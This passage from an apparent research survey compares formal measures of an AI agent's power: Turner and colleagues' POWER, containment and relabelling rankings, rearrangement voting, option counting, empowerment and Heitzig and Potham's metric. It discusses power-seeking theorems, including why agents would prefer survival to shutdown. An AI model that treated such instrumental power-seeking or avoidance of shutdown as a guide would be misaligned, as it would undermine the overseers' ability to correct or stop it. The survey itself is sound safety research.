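*Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) uses information that arrives after somebody chooses a menu but before they choose from it, without observing the later choice. In the paper's example, a retailer signs a contract with a supplier before knowing whether demand will be high or low. The contract can let the retailer choose between several orders, and which orders it offers can depend on a public index of consumer confidence.

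Suppose the retailer wants a large order if demand is high and a small one if it is low. To allow fine adjustments, let the options be lotteries over the two sizes. Raising the chance of a large order in the option meant for high demand then helps only if demand is high. Suppose confidence is equally likely to be high or low, and the retailer considers a rise of 10 percentage points under high confidence exactly as good as a rise of 20 points under low confidence. Then

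1/2 × P(high demand, given high confidence) × 10 × gain = 1/2 × P(high demand, given low confidence) × 20 × gain.

The gain, which is the extra profit per point when demand is high, is the same on both sides, so its unknown scale cancels. High demand must therefore be twice as likely after high confidence as after low confidence. If a similar comparison shows that low demand is half as likely after high confidence as after low confidence, then the probability of high demand must be 2/3 after high confidence and 1/3 after low confidence.

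If confidence did not affect demand, both ratios would be 1 and any probability would be consistent with them. Sadowski proves that with a finite set of signals, the probabilities are unique exactly when the signals lead to as many linearly independent sets of beliefs as there are tastes. Recovering the probabilities of a hundred goals would therefore take at least a hundred signals. The uniform goal distribution contains infinitely many goals, so no finite set of signals would be enough, although Sadowski also extends the theorem to infinite sets.

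A researcher could apply this method to POWER by ranking plans such as "this menu if a bank trains the agent, that menu if a game studio does". The method assumes that news about who trains the agent changes only the probabilities of goals, not the scale of their rewards. Choices cannot confirm this assumption, because Sadowski shows that any ranking that fits a model in which news changes both also fits one in which it changes only the probabilities. The resulting probabilities are unique only under that assumption.

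### Comparing the scales directly

A common yardstick would also separate probability from scale. Dekel and colleagues suggest money. If a diner does not know what they will want to eat but knows that a dollar will be worth the same to them whatever they crave, one can measure the strength of each craving in dollars. A yardstick for POWER would have to be worth the same under every goal. Money does not work for Bostrom's agents that count grains of sand or compute digits of pi, because they value it only as a means. To compare what a dollar is worth to each agent, one would already need to know how the value of a counted grain compares with that of a computed digit.

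In *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty*, Karni and Safra (2016) instead ask people to compare outcomes across moods. Someone might say they would rather listen to Beethoven's Ninth Symphony in a good mood than to Mozart's Requiem when depressed. If such judgements obey the usual axioms and agree with the person's ranking of menus, the probability of each mood is unique, provided that every mood matters to some choice. They accept that these preferences are hypothetical, since people generally cannot choose their moods, and that a person can express them only in words. The equivalent question for POWER would be whether an agent that wants to count sand gains more from counting another beach than an agent that wants digits of pi gains from computing another million. An answer would set the relative scale of the two reward functions, but neither agent's choices could show whether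 that answer was right.

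## Ranking states when no goal distribution is given

POWER depends on the probabilities of goals and the scale of their rewards, and a researcher may be unable to defend any particular choice of either. One response is to accept an incomplete ranking, placing one state above another only when every goal distribution gives that order and leaving the remaining pairs unranked.

### Comparisons that hold under every goal distribution

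State s has at least as much POWER as state t under every goal distribution D exactly when the convex hull of s's menu contains t's menu.

One direction is easy. If the hull of s contains the hull of t, then every lottery available from t is also available from s, so under any reward function the best lottery from s is at least as good as the best from t. This inequality still holds after averaging over D.

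For the other direction, suppose some lottery m in the hull of t lies outside the hull of s. In the triangle of lotteries over three outcomes, a straight line then separates m from the whole hull of s. With more outcomes, a flat surface separates them. The direction perpendicular to this line or surface, pointing towards m, is a reward function r under which m is worth more than anything on the menu of s. If D puts all its probability on r, then t has more POWER than s.

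Ruling out distributions that put all their probability on one goal doesn't help, because a distribution that puts nearly all of it on r and spreads the rest over every other goal still gives t more POWER.

The test sometimes ranks states sensibly. Suppose three rooms stand in a row, and at each step the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighboring room. From the middle room it can reach any room by the next step and stay there, so the middle room's hull contains every lottery over the three rooms. The middle room therefore has at least as much POWER as either end room, whatever the goals. The end rooms can't be ranked, because each offers something the other doesn't. An agent in the left room can stay there from the first step, while an agent in the right room must spend a step in the middle before reaching it, and the same holds in reverse.

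More often, the test can't rank the states. If each of two states can lead somewhere that the other can't, neither menu contains the other. Most irreversible choices lead to states like these. In Turner and colleagues' example, the agent chooses between shutdown, the left room and the right room, and the test leaves shutdown, L1 and R1 unranked. Tarsney expects that real agents will rarely if ever face options that containment can rank, because most choices close off some possibilities that the alternatives leave open.

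Tarsney argues that containment approximately covers some of the usual examples of instrumental goals. A destroyed agent has only one lottery over what happens next. If it could have produced the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, surviving offers everything destruction does. Free information has a similar advantage, since an agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway.

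The argument about survival requires that nobody care about being shut down in itself. In Turner and colleagues' environment, shutdown is a state with its own reward, and an agent at R1 can't reach it. If R1 had a switch that let the agent shut itself down at any time, its menu would include every option in shutdown's menu, so R1 would have at least as much POWER as shutdown under every D. Even if D gave probability 1 to the agent wanting to be shut down, the two states would only tie.

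### Allowing some goals and excluding others

Economists who study freedom of choice have a similar ranking. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, considers someone who, like Kreps's diner, has several possible preferences. One menu gives at least as much "effective freedom" as another if, under each possible preference, its best option is at least as good as the other menu's best option.

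In Foster's example, Kamala chooses among Bollywood films. On some nights she wants many dance scenes and few fights, and on other nights the reverse. Suppose film A has five more dance scenes than fights, film B has equal numbers, and film C has three more fights than dance scenes. Her two preferences rank these films in opposite orders, so no film is better than another under both. But having A and C to choose from is better under both preferences than having only B, because Kamala can pick A when she wants dancing and C when she wants fights.

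Which menus this ranking can compare depends on the list of preferences. If the list has only one preference, the ranking compares every pair of menus by their best options. If it includes all possible preferences, the ranking places one menu above another only if the first contains the second. The containment test for POWER is the corresponding case for menus of lotteries, with every reward function allowed.

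A researcher could also take a middle course and list the possible goals without assigning them probabilities. Suppose every goal on the list gives at least one of R1 and R2 a reward at least as high as shutdown's. Then R1 has at least as much POWER as shutdown under every distribution over those goals. However, the list excludes any agent that would rather be shut down than be in either state, so the conclusion depends on having a good reason to exclude such agents.

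Results of this kind exist for incomplete preferences in general. Nau drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and obtains a convex set of expected-utility functions instead of a single one. *Subjective States Without the Completeness Axiom* (2020) covers incomplete preferences with subjective states, which is what economists call tastes.

Foster reports that Kenneth Arrow objected to incomplete rankings in 1995, arguing that a concept of freedom with any operational meaning "must lead to a complete ordering". Arrow gave each preference a probability and a utility function, and scored a menu by the expected utility of its best option. This is the same formula as POWER. Foster points out that one menu scores at least as high as another under every set of probabilities exactly when it gives at least as much effective freedom. Requiring agreement only among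 a limited set of probabilities gives a ranking between Foster's and Arrow's.

Arrow's ranking gains completeness but loses a property that Foster calls composition. Under composition, a menu that is at least as good as each of two others is also at least as good as the two combined. Effective freedom satisfies this. Suppose Kamala is equally likely to want dance scenes or fights, and a film's score is its number of scenes of the kind she wants minus its number of the other kind. Each film alone then has an expected score of 0, so the second film ties with the first and with the third. But a menu with both the first and the third scores (5 + 3)/2 = 4. POWER also violates composition. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, any two dead ends tie at 1/2, but a choice between two dead ends scores 2/3. Foster's ranking avoids the problem by not ranking the single films.

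Foster also discusses a stricter ranking that Amartya Sen proposed for people who must choose before they know their preference. It requires one option on the better menu to be at least as good as everything on the other menu under every preference. Kamala's pair of films no longer beats the second film under this ranking, because neither film in the pair is good on both kinds of night. This ranking is more relevant for an AI agent that must act before it learns its goal.

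### Four ways to compare branches of a decision tree

Allowing every goal distribution includes those that are nearly certain the agent wants one particular thing. Tarsney excludes these by asking what one could assume about an agent whose goals are completely unknown. He accepts three conditions on the distribution of utility functions:

- It is symmetric, in the sense already used for D.
- It is regular, meaning that it gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small the region.
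- It gives zero probability to valuing all outcomes equally, because an agent like that would have no goals.

He doesn't assume that utilities are uniformly distributed or independent, since ignorance alone doesn't justify either assumption. A "random agent" has a utility function drawn from such a distribution, maximizes expected utility, and chooses at random between equally good options.

Tarsney then defines four relations between branches of a decision tree. Each branch has a menu of lotteries over at least three final outcomes, and the agent can randomize, so each menu is convex. The table shows what follows when branch A ranks strictly above branch B.

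| Relation | What it requires | Probability that a random agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A's menu contains B's menu and something more | More than 1/2, but not always 1 |
| Interiority | B's menu lies inside A's menu without touching its edge | 1 |
| Inclusion after relabelling | Swapping the names of outcomes turns B's menu into one that A's menu contains, with something left over | At least 1/2 |
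| Interiority after relabelling | Swapping the names of outcomes moves B's menu inside A's menu, without touching its edge | More than 1/2, but not always 1 |

These predictions hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

Suppose menu A contains every lottery on the other menu, plus some extra ones. Agents whose best lottery is on both menus choose between the menus at random, while agents who prefer one of the extra lotteries choose A. Under regularity, the agents who prefer an extra lottery have positive probability, so the total probability of choosing A is above 1/2.

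Under interiority, every agent with any preference among outcomes strictly prefers A to B, because whatever lottery is best on B, the menu of A has one that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Such an agent is therefore willing to accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach A. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might enlarge a menu in this way, if they raise the chance of success at any goal. Interiority is a very strong requirement, because the agent must be able to shift some probability between any two outcomes. It never applies in the three-state example, where each menu is a point or part of a line and has no interior.

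The relations with relabelling are based on the idea that power shouldn't depend on which particular outcomes an agent can bring about, so they can compare menus that have no outcomes in common. If we swap the names of L1 and L2 with those of R1 and R2, the menu of L1 becomes part of the menu of R1. Swapping the names of shutdown and L1 likewise makes the menu of shutdown part of the menu of L1. So inclusion after relabelling ranks R1 first, L1 second and shutdown last, as POWER does when rewards are even and independent.

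A larger menu after relabelling doesn't always make a branch more popular. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes:

- Going up gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.
- Going down offers a choice between 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery for going up into one of the two lotteries for going down, so the lower branch ranks strictly higher. But an agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it has the opposite preference, and these preferences are equally likely. The other lottery on the lower branch has an even higher chance of the second outcome, so it appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

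The additional lottery does raise the expected value of the best choice. With utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, going up scores 1/2, while going down scores 1/2 + 1/36, or about 0.53, because agents that prefer the second outcome gain from the lottery.

More agents prefer branch A to branch B than the reverse if relabelling the outcomes puts B's menu in the interior of A's. Suppose A starts with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 10%, and lets the agent add the remaining 30% to any one outcome, while B has fixed probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. Swapping the first two outcomes turns B's lottery into 60%, 20% and 20%, which is in the middle of A's menu. An agent that wants only the second outcome still chooses B, where its chance is 60% instead of at most 40%. But with independent, uniform utilities, about 62% of agents choose A. The general proof uses agents that are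 almost indifferent between B's menu and its relabelled copy. Some that slightly prefer B's menu to the copy still prefer A to both, and no corresponding group of agents that prefer B offsets them.

### Two branches that no complete ranking gets right

All four relations leave some pairs unranked, and a better definition of power couldn't fix this. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking of decision trees can predict choice even in the weakest sense, which requires only that a random agent always be at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked branch as the lower-ranked one.

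The proof works for any number of outcomes from three upward. With three, the agent chooses between these branches:

- On the "exclude" branch, it rules out one outcome, and the other two each have a probability of 1/2.
- On the "boost" branch, it raises one outcome to a probability of 3/5, and the other two each have 1/5.

Tarsney's two kinds of goal from earlier lead to different choices here. An easily pleased agent wants only to avoid one outcome, and a hard-to-please agent wants only one outcome. Both assign utility 1 to satisfactory outcomes and 0 to the rest.

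| Agent | Best result from "exclude" | Best result from "boost" |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easily pleased agent rules out the outcome it dislikes, so it is sure to be satisfied, while the hard-to-please agent wants as much probability as possible on its single favorite outcome.

Suppose all agents are easily pleased, and each outcome is equally likely to be the one they dislike. This distribution is symmetric, and every agent chooses "exclude". If all agents are instead hard to please, with each outcome equally likely to be the favorite, every agent chooses "boost". Neither distribution is regular, because each allows only three utility functions. To make either one regular, we can draw the agent from it with 99% probability and otherwise draw the agent's utilities independently and uniformly. All three of Tarsney's conditions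 then hold, and at least 99% of agents still choose the same branch as before.

A complete ranking must place either "exclude" or "boost" at least as high as the other. Either way, under some allowed distribution, nearly all agents choose the branch that the ranking implies is no more popular. Ranking them equal doesn't help, since the branches would then have to be equally popular under every allowed distribution.

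The same pair shows that symmetry doesn't determine the order of POWER scores. If two states offer these menus, the "exclude" state scores 1 and the "boost" state 4/5 when D contains only easily pleased agents, but they score 1/2 and 3/5 when D contains only hard-to-please ones. The geometry gives the same result, because neither menu contains the other. Only "exclude" can reduce an outcome's chance below 1/5, to as little as zero, and only "boost" can raise it above 1/2, to as much as 3/5. Relabelling the outcomes doesn't change this, since both menus treat them alike.

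For agents with other utilities, the choice depends on the middle outcome. If utilities are rescaled so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, the branches are equally good when the middle outcome is 1/3, and "exclude" is better when it is higher. If the original utilities are independent and uniform, the middle outcome's rescaled utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so two thirds of agents choose "exclude". This prediction depends on the distribution's assumption about how highly agents value the middle outcome relative to the other two.

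Tarsney mentions other patterns that matter when there are more outcomes. If most outcomes are about equally good and a few are extreme, an agent mainly wants control over the extreme ones. If about half are good and half are bad, it mainly wants to be sure of getting a good one. Anyone defining a measure of power has to decide which of these abilities counts for more, or leave some situations unranked.

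### Putting rearranged goals to a vote

Turner and colleagues handle the dependence on D differently. They keep the goal distribution but rearrange which states get which rewards. If the agent is certain to want only L1 under the original distribution, one rearrangement makes it want only R1, and another makes it want only shutdown. They then compare two states by counting how many of the different rearrangements give each state more POWER than the other.

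State s has at least as much POWER as state t "for most" distributions if s never loses such a vote, whichever D supplies the rearrangements:

number of rearrangements that give s more POWER ≥ number that give t more POWER, for every D.

Two simple goals show how the votes can turn out in the eight-state environment. One gives the agent a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 in the other seven, and the other swaps the 0s and 1s. Each goal has eight rearrangements, one for each state that could be the exception.

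| Contest | Votes when the agent wants one state | Votes when the agent wants to avoid one state |
|---|---|---|
| R1 against shutdown | 2 to 1 | 1 to 0 |
| L1 against shutdown | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| R1 against L1 | 2 to 2 | 1 to 0 |

The remaining votes are ties, usually because neither state can reach the exception. In each comparison, the state listed first wins some votes and ties the rest.

Proposition 6.6 explains why. It applies when the possible futures from s include a copy of the non-dominated futures from t, made by swapping pairs of states. This condition is nearly the same as Tarsney's inclusion after relabelling.

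To see how the proof works, take R1 and L1, and suppose some D gives L1 more POWER. Let D′ be the rearrangement in which L1 swaps rewards with R1, and L2 swaps with R2. Under D′, L1 is worth what the copy of its menu was worth under D. That copy is part of R1's menu, so L1's new score is no higher than R1's old score. By the same reasoning, R1's new score is at least as high as L1's old score. Putting these together,

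new score of L1 ≤ old score of R1 < old score of L1 ≤ new score of R1.

So R1 ranks higher than L1 under D′. Repeating the swap turns D′ back into D, so each distribution that ranks L1 higher is paired with a different distribution that ranks R1 higher. R1 therefore ranks higher under at least as many distributions as L1 does.

A symmetric distribution is the same after every rearrangement, so all its rearrangements rank the states identically. Since L1 never has more POWER than R1 under most rearrangements of a distribution, every symmetric distribution must give R1 at least as much POWER as L1. For the same reason, it must give L1 at least as much as shutdown. A researcher who accepts symmetry therefore doesn't need to choose a particular D to rank these three states.

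Voting doesn't rank "exclude" and "boost", however. All rearrangements of the hard-to-please goal favor "boost" or tie, while those of the easily pleased goal favor "exclude" or tie. Each state loses at least one vote, so neither has at least as much POWER as the other for most distributions.

Turner and colleagues note that their results compare only two states at a time. L1 may have at least as much POWER as shutdown under most rearrangements, and R1 at least as much as L1 under most, without both being true under most. In a simpler case, suppose one state leads to a single permanent place, another to a choice of two and a third to a choice of three, where all six places are different and a single goal gives each a different reward. The best of the two places has a higher reward than the single place in 2/3 of the rearrangements, and the best of the three has a higher reward than the best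 of the two in 3/5. Both are true together in only 1/3, so the full order fails in most rearrangements.

### Whether equal votes are a goal distribution

Each rearrangement counts equally, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is a choice. In practice, some may be more likely to be specified than others.

The equal weighting is a probability distribution over rearrangements. If the original D puts all its probability on one goal, the weighting is also an ordinary distribution over goals. For example, giving equal votes to the eight versions of "wants one state" amounts to assuming that the agent is equally likely to want any of the eight states. A state's share of the votes is then the probability that a goal drawn from this distribution favors it.

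If D contains several goals, one can choose a rearrangement of D at random and then draw a goal from it. This procedure gives a symmetric goal distribution, under which a state's POWER is the average of its POWER over all rearrangements. Voting and averaging can disagree because the vote depends only on how many rearrangements favor a state, while the average also depends on how much they favor it. In Tarsney's example of going up or down, the vote is tied for any single goal, but the average is higher for going down.

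Counting has an advantage over averaging when D contains a single goal. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change any vote, so nobody has to decide how a gain under one goal compares with a gain under another. This advantage partly disappears when D contains several goals, because the POWER scores that decide each vote are again averages.

Voting also makes no assumption about the general pattern of an agent's rewards, such as whether the agent is easily pleased. It assumes only that every way of assigning those rewards to states counts equally, which is the same kind of impartiality as Tarsney's symmetry condition.

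Unequal weights can change the result. Suppose the agent wants exactly one of the eight states. It wants shutdown with probability q, and the other seven states share the remaining probability equally. Agents that want R1 or R2 vote for R1 over shutdown, with a total weight of 2(1 − q)/7, and the vote for shutdown has weight q. Shutdown wins if q is above 2/9, or about 22%. Above the same threshold, shutdown also has more POWER under the corresponding goal distribution. With unequal weights, the pairing argument holds only if each vote for the smaller menu has no more weight than the opposing vote it is paired with.

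For this reason, Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to treating rearrangements equally. Being able to turn a desirable reward function into many undesirable ones does not show which ones human designers are likely to choose. At most, it shows that designers should use some judgment. In a later paper, Thorstad adds that assumptions about a system's architecture may also matter a great deal.

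Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find rearrangements that don't reward harmful power-seeking. How often designers would succeed depends on the probabilities of different goals, which counting rearrangements doesn't measure.

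## Checking complete measures that name no goal distribution

Some measures score every situation without naming a goal distribution. If they worked as they appear to, we could avoid both choosing a goal distribution D and using a ranking that leaves some pairs of situations unranked. The simplest counts the agent's options.

### Counting options

Ranking menus by the number of options on them satisfies both of Kreps's axioms. Adding options never lowers a menu's rank. Adding an option leaves the rank unchanged only if the option is already on the menu, and then adding it to any larger menu that contains the first would change nothing either. By Kreps's theorem, some list of tastes must reproduce the ranking.

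One such list has a taste for each option, under which that option is worth 1 and everything else 0. If there are n options in all and each taste has probability 1/n, then

expected best choice from x = (number of options on x)/n.

So counting ranks menus as if the agent wanted exactly one outcome and was equally likely to want any of the n. Tarsney's hard-to-please agents have goals of this kind. As with the diner who preferred longer menus, other goals would produce the same ranking. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a menu of k certain outcomes scores k/(k + 1), which also rises with every added option.

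Counting options fails as a measure of power when the options are lotteries. A menu that offers A for certain and B for certain has two options. Adding a lottery with an even chance of each raises the count to three, although no reward function gives the agent a reason to prefer the new option, and adding every possible mixture makes the count infinite. Counting therefore violates indifference to randomization, and with it Independence. It also violates Continuity, because the count drops from two to one when two lotteries that differ by one part in a billion become identical.

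A researcher could instead measure the size of the convex hull. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) mentions ranking by volume as one way to compare infinite menus. With three outcomes A, B and C, volume means area within the triangle of lotteries. The line from A to B and the line from A to C both have area 0, but mixing them half and half gives a parallelogram with positive area. Independence requires a mixture of two tied menus to tie with both, so no goal distribution reproduces this ranking.

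### Axioms for counting, and objections to them

In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu gave an argument for counting that doesn't mention goals. They were interested in the value of freedom of choice in itself, apart from what a person gets by using it. Their theorem, which Barberà and colleagues restate, is that counting is the only transitive ranking of finite menus with these properties:

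- Any two menus with a single option tie, because neither offers a choice.
- A menu with two options is better than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change their order.

In the proof, a menu of only steak ties with a menu of only tofu, so adding chicken to both leaves them tied. Repeating this step shows that all menus of the same length tie. Two options are better than one, and adding the same options to both menus extends this to menus of any length. The axioms therefore imply completeness without assuming it.

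Foster relaxed the axioms one at a time to see which matters most. If adding an option to a single-option menu may leave freedom unchanged, and the rule about adding options to two menus holds in only one direction, the only rankings left are those that count options up to some maximum. A count that stops at three, for example, treats menus of three, four and five options as equal. Foster concludes that the key axiom is the one that ranks all single-option menus equally.

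These shortened counts also correspond to goals. Suppose there are four outcomes, and the agent dislikes two and likes the other two, with every pair equally likely to be the disliked one. A menu with one option satisfies the agent with probability 1/2, a menu with two options with probability 5/6, and a menu with three or four with certainty. This ranks menus the same way as a count that stops at three. In general, a count that stops at k fits an agent who dislikes k − 1 outcomes. When k is 1, the agent likes every outcome and all menus tie. When k is the total number of outcomes, the agent likes only one and every option counts. Choosing where to stop counting therefore gives the same ranking as choosing how many outcomes the agent dislikes.

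*Maximizing Freedom of Decision* (Suppes, 1987) gives related axioms under which the freedom of two menus with no shared options adds up when they are combined. An expected best choice adds up this way only if no goal gives value to more than one option. If a diner values steak at 1 and fish at 0.5 on the same evening, a menu with both is worth 1, not 1.5. Suppes notes that Kreps's axioms follow from his stronger ones, so every ranking that satisfies his axioms can be written as an expected best choice.

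One of Suppes's examples is a person who counts only options of a certain kind, such as civil liberties. The corresponding goal distribution spreads the probability equally over the civil liberties and gives none to other options. Another example is a measure that adds up the utilities of all the options, so enough modest choices outweigh a life of luxury with few choices. When this measure is written as an expected best choice, a luxury worth ten times as much as a modest option becomes a goal with ten times the weight.

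Amartya Sen objected to the axiom about single options. He argued that someone who may only walk home has more freedom that matters than someone who may only hop home on one leg, because people prefer walking. The objection applies equally to POWER with a symmetric D, which gives all certain dead ends the same value.

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden showed how hard it is to keep the axiom while taking preferences into account. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to a menu with only hopping should then increase freedom, and adding hopping to a menu with only walking should leave it unchanged. But if walking alone ties with hopping alone, these judgements are inconsistent:

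hop or walk ≻ hop ~ walk ~ hop or walk.

Counting avoids the contradiction by treating hopping as a real addition. In terms of goals, this means assigning some probability to the agent wanting to hop.

Pattanaik and Xu could reply that they value choice itself, and that the goals are only one way to write their formula. Barberà and colleagues trace such views to John Stuart Mill, who thought making choices develops human faculties, and to Robert Nozick, who thought people give their lives meaning by shaping them. These are reasons to care about human freedom, but they don't help measure how much an AI agent could achieve.

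Kenneth Arrow instead understood freedom as flexibility for a person whose preferences are uncertain, and measured it by the expected value of the best choice. Arrow (2006), in *Freedom and Social Choice*, still gave this view mild support. Foster points out that Arrow's formula reduces to counting options when every preference order is equally likely and an option's utility is the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself.

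With three options and no ties in the preference orders, menus of one, two and three options then score 2, 8/3 and 3. Counting ranks the menus in the same order, but on Arrow's scores each added option raises the score by less, so the two measures rank some gambles differently. An even chance of one option or three has an average count of 2, the same as two options for certain. On Arrow's scores the gamble averages 2.5, which is less than the 8/3 for two options. Foster considers the assumptions behind this special case unrealistic, and takes them to be implicit in counting.

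### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. It treats the environment as a communication channel. The agent chooses an action, and an observer who sees only the resulting state tries to work out which action it was. The more the observer can learn, the more control the agent has.

The definition uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

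H = sum of p × log₂(1/p), over all possible results with probability p.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and eight equally likely results have 3 bits. The information that the state carries about the action is

H(state) − H(state, given the action).

The first term is the uncertainty about the resulting state, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Empowerment is the channel capacity, the highest value of this difference over all probability distributions over actions.

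In a world without chance, knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the state, so the second term is 0. The first term is highest when all k reachable states are equally likely, which gives log₂ k. Empowerment therefore ranks situations by the number of reachable states, as counting does. The goals that fit counting also fit empowerment, for instance ending in one particular state, with every state equally likely to be the goal.

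In Turner and colleagues' environment, an agent that looks one step ahead has an empowerment of 0 bits at shutdown and 1 bit at both L1 and R1. POWER ranks R1 above L1, because an agent on the left can't stay at L2. Empowerment is still equal at L1 and R1 when the agent looks two steps ahead, since it can end up at either of two places from each. The two differ only if one counts sequences of states instead of final states, which gives four sequences from R1 (2 bits) and three from L1 (about 1.58 bits). So a researcher who uses empowerment still has to decide which differences between futures matter.

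When actions have random outcomes, empowerment depends on how reliable the actions are. Suppose one agent can aim for any of three states, reaching the intended one with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Its empowerment is about 0.66 bits, less than the 1 bit of a second agent that can choose between two of these states with certainty. But if each agent wants one of the three states, with each state equally likely to be the goal, the first agent succeeds with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 2/3, so the expected value of the best choice ranks the first agent higher. A different goal distribution D could rank them as empowerment does. For example, if each agent wants only to avoid one of the states, the first succeeds with probability 0.9 and the second with certainty.

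For other comparisons, no D can agree with empowerment. For example, suppose two machines each have a button for A and a button for B. Half of the time, the result doesn't depend on which button is pressed. In those cases, the first machine produces C and the second produces A.

On the first machine, outcomes A and B reveal which button the agent pressed and C reveals nothing, so the empowerment is 0.5 bits. On the second machine, A can result from either button, so the empowerment is only 0.32 bits. Each machine's menu is a half-and-half mixture of "A or B" with a dead end, which is C on the first machine and A on the second. Every dead end has 0 bits of empowerment, so a D that reproduced empowerment would have to give these two dead ends the same value. By Independence, the two machines would then tie, but their empowerment differs.

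Empowerment satisfies the other axioms. Any two values are comparable, small changes in the probabilities have small effects, and some situations score above others. Extra actions can't lower the maximum, because those actions can be given probability zero.

### Adding up attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment lacks a clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals. Their own metric combines a person's chances of reaching each goal on a list. The attainment of a goal, written C, is the discounted probability that the person will reach it. Their 2026 paper derives the rest of the formula from seven axioms:

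| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only the levels of attainment matter, not which goals have them | The same function f applies to every goal |
| Continuity and increase | Power changes smoothly, and rises when any goal becomes more attainable | f and an outer function F are continuous and increasing |
| Independence across goals | A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect their order | The contributions of the goals add up |
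| Unreachable Goal Invariance | Adding a goal with no chance of success changes nothing | f(0) = 0 |
| Reliability Preference | Power rises if an easier goal gains what a harder one loses | f is convex |
| Delay Invariance | Multiplying every attainment by the same factor doesn't change any order | f is a power function |
| Composition Additivity | Power in two unrelated activities adds up | F is a logarithm |

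Their independence axiom concerns separate goals, while the Independence axiom for menus concerns mixtures.

The first three axioms imply that power has the form F(f(C₁) + f(C₂) + …), by a theorem the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1959. Delay Invariance then restricts f to a power function with a positive exponent, a power function with a negative exponent, or a logarithm. Some goals may be unreachable, which gives them a C of 0, and the last two functions are undefined at 0, so the exponent must be positive. Reliability Preference requires this exponent, ζ, to be above 1.

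Composition Additivity determines F. Suppose a person can choose any of four jobs and, independently, any of eight towns. There are 32 combinations of a job and a town, so the sums multiply, and F has to turn multiplication into addition. A logarithm does this, giving 2 bits for the jobs, 3 for the towns and 5 for both. The result is the formula given earlier:

power = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …).

Suppose ζ = 1, the goals are sets of final outcomes, and the person is fully rational. For each goal, the person picks the lottery on the menu with the highest chance of success. The sum inside the logarithm is then the number of goals multiplied by the average chance of success. This average is the expected value of the best choice when each goal is equally likely and reaching it gives a reward of 1. The logarithm doesn't change the order, so the metric ranks situations by this expected value.

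Reliability Preference rules out this case, because moving some attainment from a harder goal to an easier one would leave the sum unchanged. The two machines show what happens at Heitzig and Potham's preferred value, ζ = 2, if the goals are A, B and C:

| Measure | Ignored press gives C | Ignored press gives A |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chances of A, B and C | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 0 |
| Empowerment | 0.50 bits | 0.32 bits |
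| Heitzig and Potham's metric, ζ = 1 | 0.58 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Heitzig and Potham's metric, ζ = 2 | −0.42 bits | 0.32 bits |

The machines tie at ζ = 1, as Independence requires. At ζ = 2 the second machine is better because it can guarantee A. No goal distribution can produce both this ranking and the tie between dead ends. Empowerment violates Independence in the opposite direction, because it scores the first machine higher when its results reveal which button the agent pressed.

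The main argument for ζ = 2 is based on symmetry. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty, their power is log₂ k. If each outcome has probability 1/k whatever they do, their power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham interpret the second case as one in which nature has all the power, and suggest that the person's power should then be as far below 0 as it is above 0 in the first case. With four outcomes, this means 2 bits in the first case and −2 bits in the second, which requires ζ = 2. This is an elegant convention, but it doesn't show that a person would trade reliability against variety at that rate.

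For a fully rational person, the metric satisfies Monotonicity at any ζ, since a longer menu can't reduce the highest chance of reaching a goal. For people who make mistakes, longer menus can reduce power. Heitzig and Potham consider a person choosing among k actions, each of which achieves a different goal. The person picks the right action with probability

e^β/(e^β + k − 1),

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). At β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19 options. With 19 options, the person picks the right one 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, they are right only 17% of the time, and their power falls to 1.5 bits. A robot that maximized empowerment would offer as many options as it could.

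Mistakes can also make a slower procedure better. Suppose a person gives a robot one of two orders and presses the wrong button 10% of the time, and each step of delay multiplies attainment by 0.99. If the robot obeys immediately, the attainment of each goal is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, and starts again whenever the answers disagree, the attainment rises to 0.96. Asking twice lowers it slightly, because the extra delay reduces attainment more than the added accuracy increases it. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot maximizing empowerment would have no reason to ask, since that measure does not account for human mistakes.

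Neutrality gives every goal on the list the same weight, so the weights depend on what is on the list. Suppose one town has a bus to the coast and another has a bus to the mountains. If the goals are "reach the coast" and "reach the mountains", people in both towns have 0 bits of power. If "reach the coast" is replaced with ten goals, one for each of ten beaches, and passengers can get off at any of them, people in the first town have 3.3 bits.

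Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the metric, or let someone manipulate it, because some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest instead making every state in the robot's model of the world a separate goal. Nobody then has to list the goals, but the weights depend on how finely the model divides the world, as they did with the lamp in room B.

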